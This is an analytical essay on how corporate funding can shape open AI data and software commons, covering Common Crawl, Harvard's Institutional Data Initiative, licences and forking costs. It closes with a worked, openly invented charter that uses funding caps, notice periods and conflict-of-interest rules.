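Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl, and his family paid for nearly all its work for about 15 years. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each donated $250,000 to it in 2023. American tax filings can confirm only part of this history. A private foundation must list its grants, so anyone can trace money that came through one. A charity like Common Crawl reports its total contributions, but the public copy of its return leaves out donors' names, and companies need not publish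 their gifts. The return can therefore show whether Common Crawl received at least $500,000 that year, but not whether the two companies gave it.

The same article described a dispute over paywalled news articles. On many news sites, the full text reaches the reader's browser before a script hides it. Common Crawl's crawler does not run the script, so it saves the text. Publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove their work. The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl had told some of them that removal was under way, although its archive files appeared unchanged since 2016. It also reported that Common Crawl's search tool showed no results for some sites whose pages were in the archive.

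Common Crawl denied misleading publishers. It said it collects only publicly accessible pages, does not log in to sites or evade access restrictions, and obeys the standard instructions sites use to block crawlers. Its director, Rich Skrenta, also argued that the archive's file format makes deletion difficult. These points answer the charge of breaking into paywalled sites better than the charge about removals, because the difficulty of deleting pages is a reason not to promise to remove them.

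Common Crawl was archiving the open web long before AI companies gave it money, so the donations cannot explain its basic policy. They may still affect how it responds to objections, because an organization funded by the archive's heaviest users and not by publishers has a financial reason to remove material slowly. No public evidence shows that the donors asked for this. The donors' interest and the founders' belief in an open web both favor keeping material in the archive, so influence is hard to detect and may be unnecessary.

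### Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative

Harvard's law school library runs the Institutional Data Initiative, which prepares library collections for use in AI. It launched in December 2024 with what the Associated Press described as "unrestricted gifts" from Microsoft and OpenAI. Its first large release, in June 2025, contained the text of 983,004 out-of-copyright books in 254 languages. Google had scanned the books for Harvard in a project that began in 2006. The initiative has also worked with the Boston Public Library on old newspapers.

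The funders had little room to shape this first collection, since copyright law and Google's earlier scanning had largely determined which books were available. The initiative's staff work for the university, so neither company can dismiss them. But both companies that funded the launch are in the same industry and train models on text, and they can influence the choice of the next collection. Millions of pages of clean English newspapers would be more useful to them than a small archive in a language with few readers, and the initiative could choose the newspapers without anyone asking it to. If it published a list of the collections libraries offered and its reasons for choosing among them, outsiders could check whether its choices favor the funders.

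The first release's early-access terms also allowed only non-commercial use and prohibited redistribution. Such terms may be sensible while staff correct errors, but they leave the initiative as the only source of the cleaned data, so a library that disagreed with the initiative's direction could not publish its own copy.

### Computing credits, hosting and early access

In-kind donations can carry unwritten conditions. Computing credits usually work only on the donor's machines and expire on a set date. A project that builds its software around those machines will find it harder to leave, and one that must use its credits before they expire will favour work that is ready to run.

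Credits can also limit what researchers examine. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that AI companies may give outside evaluators credits worth $1,000 or more, but can monitor how the evaluators use them and withdraw access. The evaluators often cannot confirm that the version they test is the one the public uses. OpenAI's terms also forbid using its models' output to develop competing models. Under those terms, an open-model project could use free access to write documentation but not to produce training data, which might be what it most needs.

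Free hosting can be worth far more than a donor's cash. Amazon stores Common Crawl's archive at no charge. By 2024 the archive had reached about 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing that much would cost $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million a year, almost ten times the gift The Atlantic attributed to OpenAI. Cheaper storage would reduce the figure, and Amazon's own cost is lower than the price it charges customers. But a list of cash donations would still omit what may be the most critical contribution, because without free hosting the commons would have to find the money quickly or take its data offline.

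Early access rewards members for paying. The PyTorch Foundation, for example, lets board members try features before others, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This advantage is modest for software but can be larger for data, because a company that receives a dataset six months early can train on it before its rivals do. Early access also gives the company a reason to care which dataset comes next, and releasing the data to everyone on the same day would weaken that reason.

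### Licences that nobody can withdraw

A licence can protect users of open software and data after a funder or host changes its mind. PyTorch uses a permissive licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code if they credit its creators. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable, except for patent rights, which a user can lose by suing over patents. If a company closed such a project, users could keep the last open version.

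Tan and colleagues point out that the licence for Meta's Llama models contains restrictive terms and is explicitly revocable, and that Meta can add restrictions to later models or stop releasing them. An engineer at the Chinese company Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that Meta's approval process excluded applicants in mainland China. A public service built on such a model depends on the company's continued permission, even though it has the model files on its own computers.

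Irrevocable licences, like the Structural Genomics Consortium's no-patent rule, protect existing results but not the choice of new work. They also do not oblige anyone to correct a fault or release the next version.

If a publisher or a private person persuades Common Crawl to delete a page, the deletion does not affect copies that companies have already downloaded. A data commons that promises everyone permanent access cannot also promise contributors that they may withdraw their data. It can check contributors' rights and consent before release, which makes the work slower and more expensive, or accept that some removals will be incomplete.

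### When a fork is realistic

A fork is a copy of a project that a separate group develops in its own direction. Forking protects the agenda more than any other safeguard described here, because dissatisfied users can take the existing work and choose the next step themselves. Even the possibility of a fork can be enough, since a sponsor that knows half the programmers could leave with the code has a reason to listen to them.

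In 2021 the company behind the search software Elasticsearch replaced its open-source licence with more restrictive ones. Amazon then forked the software, copying the last open version and continuing it as OpenSearch, and in 2024 moved the project to the Linux Foundation. This shows that the right to fork can work in practice, but Amazon is one of the world's largest technology companies. Volunteers with the same legal right might have lacked the staff to keep the software secure.

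Computing costs make the right to fork much harder to use for AI models. Copying a model's trained weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, costs almost nothing, and a fork can adjust them for a new purpose fairly cheaply, but training a new model costs far more. A member of the German-led project OpenGPT-X told Linåker and colleagues that it used 800,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time to train its model Teuken-7B, not counting experiments. The table adds an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour and five programmers who cost $200,000 each a year. The last row is based on an assumed training run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days.

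| What the fork must do in its first year | Computing | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain software | Negligible | $1 million | $1 million |
| Train a new model the size of Teuken-7B | $1.6 million | $1 million | $2.6 million |
| Train a much larger model | $43.2 million | $1 million | $44.2 million |

A group that can raise $3 million a year could credibly threaten to fork the software or the small model, but not the large one. These figures understate the difficulty of forking a large model, because large models need more staff, failed training runs cost money, and users expect a new version every few months. Running a model for the public also requires processors all year. Falling prices help a fork match last year's model but may not help it keep up with this year's.

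The source of the money matters as much as the amount. If the only companies able to donate $43 million in computing time are those whose influence caused the dispute, the fork would still depend on them. A fork is therefore a strong protection for software and a useful one for small models, but a weak one for the largest models unless a public supercomputer or another independent supplier is ready to provide the computing time.

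Data commons fall in between. Anyone with enough storage can copy an open archive, but a web archive goes out of date, and a new crawler must win the trust of websites that may block it. GISAID's terms prohibit such copying, so to replace it, many laboratories would have to submit their data again elsewhere.

### Public funding or company leadership

Tan and colleagues conclude that open-source AI will not by itself give most people real access to AI. They compare it to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide. Someone must pay to run a model, adapt it to local needs and keep it safe, and the companies that can afford this also collect the data users generate. Tan and colleagues want governments to fund this work as well as the initial training, and they want publicly accountable institutions to host the models.

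Public computing has already produced useful open models. BLOOM was trained on a French state supercomputer, and the non-profit groups LAION and EleutherAI trained models on public machines in Europe and the United States. Teuken-7B's developers released it partly because taxpayers had paid for it. Tan and colleagues concede that European governments funded so many separate national-language models that no project had enough computing power to reach the frontier. But newer European projects combine more languages in one model.

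Public hosting would reduce the power of companies that offer credits and storage, but it would give power to the people who allocate supercomputer time. A government might prefer projects that help its own industry, as Macron's hopes for Current AI suggest. The proposal's supporters also have a stake in it. Its lead author, Joshua Tan, is affiliated with Current AI, which raises public money for open AI.

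The best argument for company leadership is its record. PyTorch became the dominant toolkit while Meta controlled it, and almost 70% of machine-learning papers that published code came to use it. A single company can decide quickly and keep paying for routine maintenance. A developer at EleutherAI thought BigScience's committees had taken "a lot of work, a lot of time" and ended in compromise. Yue and Nagle argue on theoretical grounds that a company doing most of the work has less reason to invest once it loses control, and PyTorch's handover fits this prediction.

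Foster gives another reason to expect companies to keep releasing models. They compete for technological leadership, and openness helps them spread their technology to other firms, which can learn from it and perhaps catch up. Even a partly open model can help a small company that could never train its own. But companies stay open only while it serves their strategy. When Meta stepped back from PyTorch, others could maintain the code, but if a company stepped back from a large model, users would be left with a version that soon became outdated. Company leadership is therefore safer for shared software than for the largest models. For those models, public money is most useful if it pays for computing time that no AI company can withdraw.

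## A charter for an AI data commons, worked through with numbers

The commons in this section, including its funders and figures, is invented. It collects text, speech and images, checks that it is allowed to share them, and releases them for anyone who wants to train or test AI models. It receives $20 million a year, with $4 million from each of three AI developers, $5 million from a government and $3 million from a foundation.

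### Two caps and what they cost

A 25% cap on each funder's share of the budget, like DNDi's, changes nothing here. Each of the three developers supplies 20%, the government 25% and the foundation 15%, so all five comply. But the developers together supply 60%, and they would probably take the same position on a dataset that exposed faults in their models.

Suppose the founders add a 40% sector cap. If the other funders still give $8 million, that money must make up 60% of the budget, so the total falls to $8 million / 0.6 = $13.3 million. The government gives the same amount as before, but its share rises to 37.5%, which exceeds the funder cap.

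| Funder | At the start | 40% sector cap, no new money | 40% sector cap, $4 million of new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers together | $12 million (60%) | $5.3 million (40%) | $8 million (40%) |
| Government | $5 million (25%) | $5 million (37.5%) | $5 million (25%) |
| Foundation | $3 million (15%) | $3 million (22.5%) | $3 million (15%) |
| New non-industry funder | None | None | $4 million (20%) |
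| Total | $20 million | $13.3 million | $20 million |

The five original funders cannot meet both caps, whatever they give. The government and the foundation may supply at most 25% each and the developers 40% together, which adds up to only 90%. The commons therefore needs at least three non-industry funders, and the founders should work this out before they sign anything.

The last two columns show what independence costs. Without new funders, the commons loses $6.7 million a year, a third of its budget. With $4 million a year of new non-industry money, its budget stays the same, because each extra dollar from outside the industry lets it accept 67 cents more from the developers. That $4 million would be 4% of the roughly $100 million a year that the philanthropic fund Humanity AI plans to spend, though many other projects are competing for the same money.

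The commons could phase in the sector cap, at 60% in the first year, 50% in the second and 40% in the third. To keep its budget at $20 million, it would need $2 million of new non-industry money in the second year and another $2 million in the third. DNDi seems to have tightened its own cap over time. In 2015, it described "concerted efforts" to keep each donor to around 25%, and it now states the limit without qualification. Its largest donor in 2025, the British government, supplied 19% of its income, according to DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026).

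### The rules and the evidence for them

Two existing organisations provide models for much of the charter. The Global Innovation Fund, a London charity that backs projects for people living on less than $5 a day, sets out its rules in the *GIF Governance Handbook* (2020). The Global Health Innovative Technology Fund (GHIT) takes money from drug companies to develop treatments for infectious diseases. Tachi Yamada, who helped create it, described its structure in the National Academies' *Exploring Partnership Governance in Global Health* (2018).

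The table rates the support for each rule. Support is "strong" if a large comparison or a well-documented event shows that the rule works or that its absence does harm. It is "suggestive" if organisations with the rule have good records that something else might explain, or if cases show the problem without testing the remedy. "Reasoned only" means the rule rests only on arguments from incentives or arithmetic.

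| Rule | Main case or study | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No funder supplies more than 25% | DNDi | Suggestive |
| AI developers together supply at most 40% | The withdrawal model | Reasoned only |
| No director works for a funder | Health Effects Institute, GHIT | Suggestive |
| Donated computing counts towards both caps | Pfeffer and Salancik on critical resources | Reasoned only |
| Developers' gifts have no earmarks | WHO's two budgets, World Bank trust funds | Suggestive |
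| An independent panel chooses projects from an open call | Global Innovation Fund, NIH's alcohol trial | Suggestive |
| The commons publishes every funding agreement | Kasenda and colleagues on drug trials | Strong on the need for disclosure |
| People with a conflict leave the room | Gavi, DNDi | Suggestive |
| Reserves cover 4.5 months of spending | DNDi | Suggestive |
| Funders give 12 months' notice before they stop paying | Coca-Cola's 15-day exit clause, the withdrawal model | Reasoned only |
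| Licences are irrevocable | OpenSearch | Strong for data already released |
| Weakening a rule takes seven of nine directors | CEPI's loosened access policy | Suggestive |

The charter provides for nine directors. The Health Effects Institute's public and industry sponsors jointly approve its board, which excludes their employees. GHIT's funders sit on a council whose only job is to select the board's chair, and the other directors are independent experts. According to Devex's *How innovative financing and partnerships are transforming the infectious disease product pipeline*, GHIT also keeps the companies that fund it off its selection committee, advisory panel and management team.

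The charter combines these designs. A majority of the developers and a majority of the other funders must both approve the chair, and the board recruits the other eight directors through public advertisements. If the two groups cannot agree on a chair within 90 days, the board chooses. Directors serve four years and no funder can recall them. A board like this is unusual, since independent members hold only 74 of the 1,001 seats Shipton counted. The charter limits the board to nine directors because interviewees in *Understanding the political economy of reforming global health initiatives* described the boards of some large health partnerships as unwieldy and slow.

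If the funders insist on seats, the Global Innovation Fund's formula is a reasonable fallback. It has at least two independent directors for each one that funders elect, and funders' votes depend on how much they give. On a nine-seat board, funders would elect three directors, and a candidate would need a third of the votes to be sure of a seat. With 60% of the votes, the developers could fill one seat and have 27% left over, while the other funders would fill one and have 7% left, so the developers would probably win the third seat too. A 40% sector cap would reverse these positions and so affect who wins most of the funders' seats.

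Donated computing needs its own rule because a cap that counts only cash can miss a programme's main resource. In 2025, DNDi recorded €16.0 million of in-kind contributions, equal to a third of its €48.5 million income. Of these contributions, €14.0 million was for visceral leishmaniasis, a deadly parasitic disease. That was nearly twice what DNDi itself spent on all its leishmaniasis projects. DNDi values these gifts at market prices and discloses them in the notes to its accounts, but it records only what partners agree to declare.

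The charter values donated computing at the lowest price the commons would pay for it elsewhere. If a developer's list price is $4 million and a rival would charge $2.7 million, the gift counts as $2.7 million. The caps apply to each programme as well as to the whole budget. Once a year, staff check that the commons' software runs on another supplier's machines.

A ban on all earmarks would be unrealistic. DNDi prefers unrestricted money, but only 35% of its 2025 income was unrestricted. The Global Innovation Fund seeks unrestricted money as far as possible but makes exceptions for funders that can pay only for certain sectors or places. The charter bans earmarks on developers' gifts and lets other funders earmark up to half of theirs for purposes such as datasets that test commercial models. This would leave at least $14 million of the $20 million budget free of earmarks.

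Anyone may nominate a dataset, and staff publish each draft call for proposals so that anyone, including developers, can comment publicly. A panel with no funders on it then chooses the projects and publishes its reasons. The Global Innovation Fund does not invite donors to comment on its investment decisions, and it forbids directors to lobby for particular proposals. The Health Effects Institute lets its sponsors advise on priorities but not select studies, as Greenbaum explained in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022).

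For a $20 million budget, a reserve of 4.5 months is $7.5 million, which would take five years to build at $1.5 million a year. In 2025, DNDi used reserves to make up for part of a fall in income. The Gates Foundation cut one of its grants to DNDi from $8.2 million to $2.0 million, and DNDi's total income fell by 15%. DNDi cut its spending by nearly a fifth and covered the remaining deficit of €4.4 million from other reserves, leaving its €22.5 million security reserve untouched.

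The last rule helps prevent the others from being gradually weakened, but a rule that is hard to change can also block changes an organisation needs. Mark Dybul, a former head of the Global Fund, told the National Academies' workshop that the Fund could not remove its blocking rule because the members who benefited from it voted against any change. As a result, Dybul said, the Fund could not add new countries to its board. The charter therefore requires seven votes to weaken a safeguard but only five to change administrative matters, such as the size of the board.

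### Wording for gifts and conflicts of interest

The gift clauses below adapt the WHO Foundation's *Gift Acceptance Policy* (2021) and the *Funding Policy* of MDIF, a fund that invests in independent news media.

- A donor gains no privilege, competitive advantage or early access to data by giving.
- The commons accepts a gift only if it gives the donor no direct or indirect means of influencing which datasets the commons funds, releases or declines.
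- The commons may decline or return any gift. If a gift creates a conflict of interest, the board refuses it or accepts it for general use only.
- The commons names every donor and publishes every agreement, including requests that donors make informally.

MDIF applies its test of influence to governments, and the charter extends it to every donor. The WHO Foundation lets its management approve requests for anonymity, but the charter has no such exception. The second promise depends on the caps and reserves, because no clause can make it true while losing a donor would close the commons.

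The conflict-of-interest clauses draw on the policies of DNDi and the Global Innovation Fund.

- Directors, panel members and staff declare jobs, payments, shares, patents and sponsored travel when they join, once a year, and whenever these change. The commons publishes the declarations.
- A person has a conflict if a decision could affect a company in which they have an interest. This includes a decision to test the company's products or to build an alternative to them.
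- A person with a conflict leaves before the discussion starts and does not vote.
- If someone fails to declare a conflict, two people with no ties to the company review every decision that person took part in.
- The commons does not invest its reserves in companies that fund it.

The second clause covers the case that Partnership on AI's policy leaves unclear. The fourth clause adapts DNDi's retrospective review. DNDi and the Global Innovation Fund both keep declarations confidential, and publishing them may deter some good candidates.

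The clause on reserves responds to *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships* (2011), in which Stuckler, Basu and McKee examined five large American foundations. They found that staff disclosure rules did not always cover a foundation's investments or its choice of board members. In 2010, for example, McDonald's and Coca-Cola made up about a tenth of the Gates Foundation trust's share portfolio. They concluded that transparency or staff recusal alone may not prevent conflicts of interest.

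### Three tests

The tests assume that the commons has reached the $20 million budget in the last column of the first table, so each developer gives about $2.7 million.

Developer A asks the commons to delay a dataset of speech in ten neglected languages for six months, because some speakers may not have consented and because A is about to launch its own speech product. Under the charter, the commons publishes the request and considers only the consent concern, since consent, privacy, security and legal rights are the only grounds for delay. A reviewer with no ties to A has 30 days to check the consent forms. If 3% of the recordings lack a consent form, the commons removes them and releases the rest.

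The delay is at most a month, compared with up to 120 days in some of Coca-Cola's agreements. The check has to come before release because the commons cannot recall data released under an irrevocable licence. If A supplied the recordings, it already has a copy, so a six-month delay would hold back only its rivals. The charter does not protect against influence through a friendly phone call that staff never record.

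Developer B, which donates only computing, decides to withdraw it and must give 12 months' notice. If the commons needs 18 months to find a new donor, it has to buy six months of computing for $1.3 million. Moving its software might cost another $0.5 million. A full reserve of $7.5 million would easily cover both costs. Without notice, the commons would need $4.5 million, and a two-year-old commons that had saved only $3 million would run out of money after about 11 months.

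B's departure also puts the government over the funder cap, because the budget falls to $17.3 million and the government's unchanged $5 million becomes 29% of it. If the charter made the commons return money at that point, the commons would lose part of the government's gift as well as B's funding. The charter therefore allows two years to correct a breach caused by another funder's departure.

All three developers then oppose a project to collect cases in which commercial AI models gave dangerous medical advice. In the withdrawal model, the project is worth $2.5 million. Staff believe that going ahead would raise the chance of all three leaving by 50 percentage points, and that replacing them would take 18 months.

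| Rules in force | Money lost if all three leave | Expected loss | The project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the sector cap nor notice | $18 million | $9 million | Dropped |
| Sector cap only | $12 million | $6 million | Dropped |
| 12 months' notice only | $6 million | $3 million | Dropped |
| Sector cap and notice | $4 million | $2 million | Goes ahead |

It takes both rules to save the project. The developers cannot vote to stop it, so their main power is the threat to leave. If staff were certain that all three would leave, the expected loss would be $4 million even with both rules, and dropping the project would be the better choice. If the notice period were 18 months, as long as it takes to replace the developers, they could not cause a funding gap, but they might refuse to sign such a long commitment.

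### Would strict rules drive funders away?

Dybul raised a version of this objection about the Global Fund, asking why a country would give money if it could neither sit on the board nor vote. CEPI's loosened access policy also supports this objection, because companies' reluctance contributed to the change.

But some companies do pay without having control. Drug companies fund GHIT but have no say in which projects it supports. Carmakers have sponsored the Health Effects Institute for more than 45 years, and *About HEI* lists more than 390 research projects. The institute has since used the same design with the oil and gas industry. According to HEI Energy's *Our mission*, the industry funds its energy research jointly with government agencies and foundations, under a board with no ties to the sponsors.

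These examples are encouraging but leave out companies that refused to join. Carmakers also had a legal duty to study their vehicles' health effects, but AI developers have no comparable duty to fund shared data. They would still have a commercial reason to contribute, because they could train their models on everything the commons released.

The charter can be worthwhile even if it drives some funders away. If one developer refused its terms, the commons would have $17.3 million instead of $20 million, but it would still do better with the charter if agenda capture would otherwise have destroyed more than 13% of the value of its work. If all three developers refused, the threshold would be 40%. Nobody has measured this loss for any partnership, but a commons that mainly tested its funders' models could plausibly lose more than 40%. One that mostly digitised old books probably would not,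 and could reasonably accept a looser sector cap.

### Would the commons lose expertise?

AI developers know which kinds of data improve a model and which mistakes are serious. At the National Academies' workshop, Steve Davis of PATH pointed out that companies often appoint directors with conflicts of interest because they need those directors' knowledge, and he recommended disclosure and recusal rather than exclusion. Dybul added that most other board members, including grant recipients, have far greater conflicts than industry representatives.

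Dybul's point is a good reason to apply the conflict-of-interest clauses to universities and libraries that may seek grants. It is a weaker reason to give developers seats. A university with a conflict might win a grant it does not deserve, but it cannot threaten to withdraw 13% of the budget, as a developer could.

The commons can get much of the expertise in other ways. DNDi, for example, relies on former drug company scientists on its advisory committee. The charter lets former AI developers' employees join the panel two years after they leave if they have sold their shares. Current employees have no vote, but they can advise on technical questions in writing, for example by pointing out that a planned dataset duplicates an existing one. The commons publishes their advice with the staff's replies.

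Written advice is slower than a conversation, and companies will not publish everything they know. A developer may have spent millions of dollars discovering that a method fails and not want to tell its competitors. The panel could read such evidence in confidence and publish a summary of how it affected the decision, but some companies would still withhold it, and the commons would sometimes pay for work that had already failed elsewhere.
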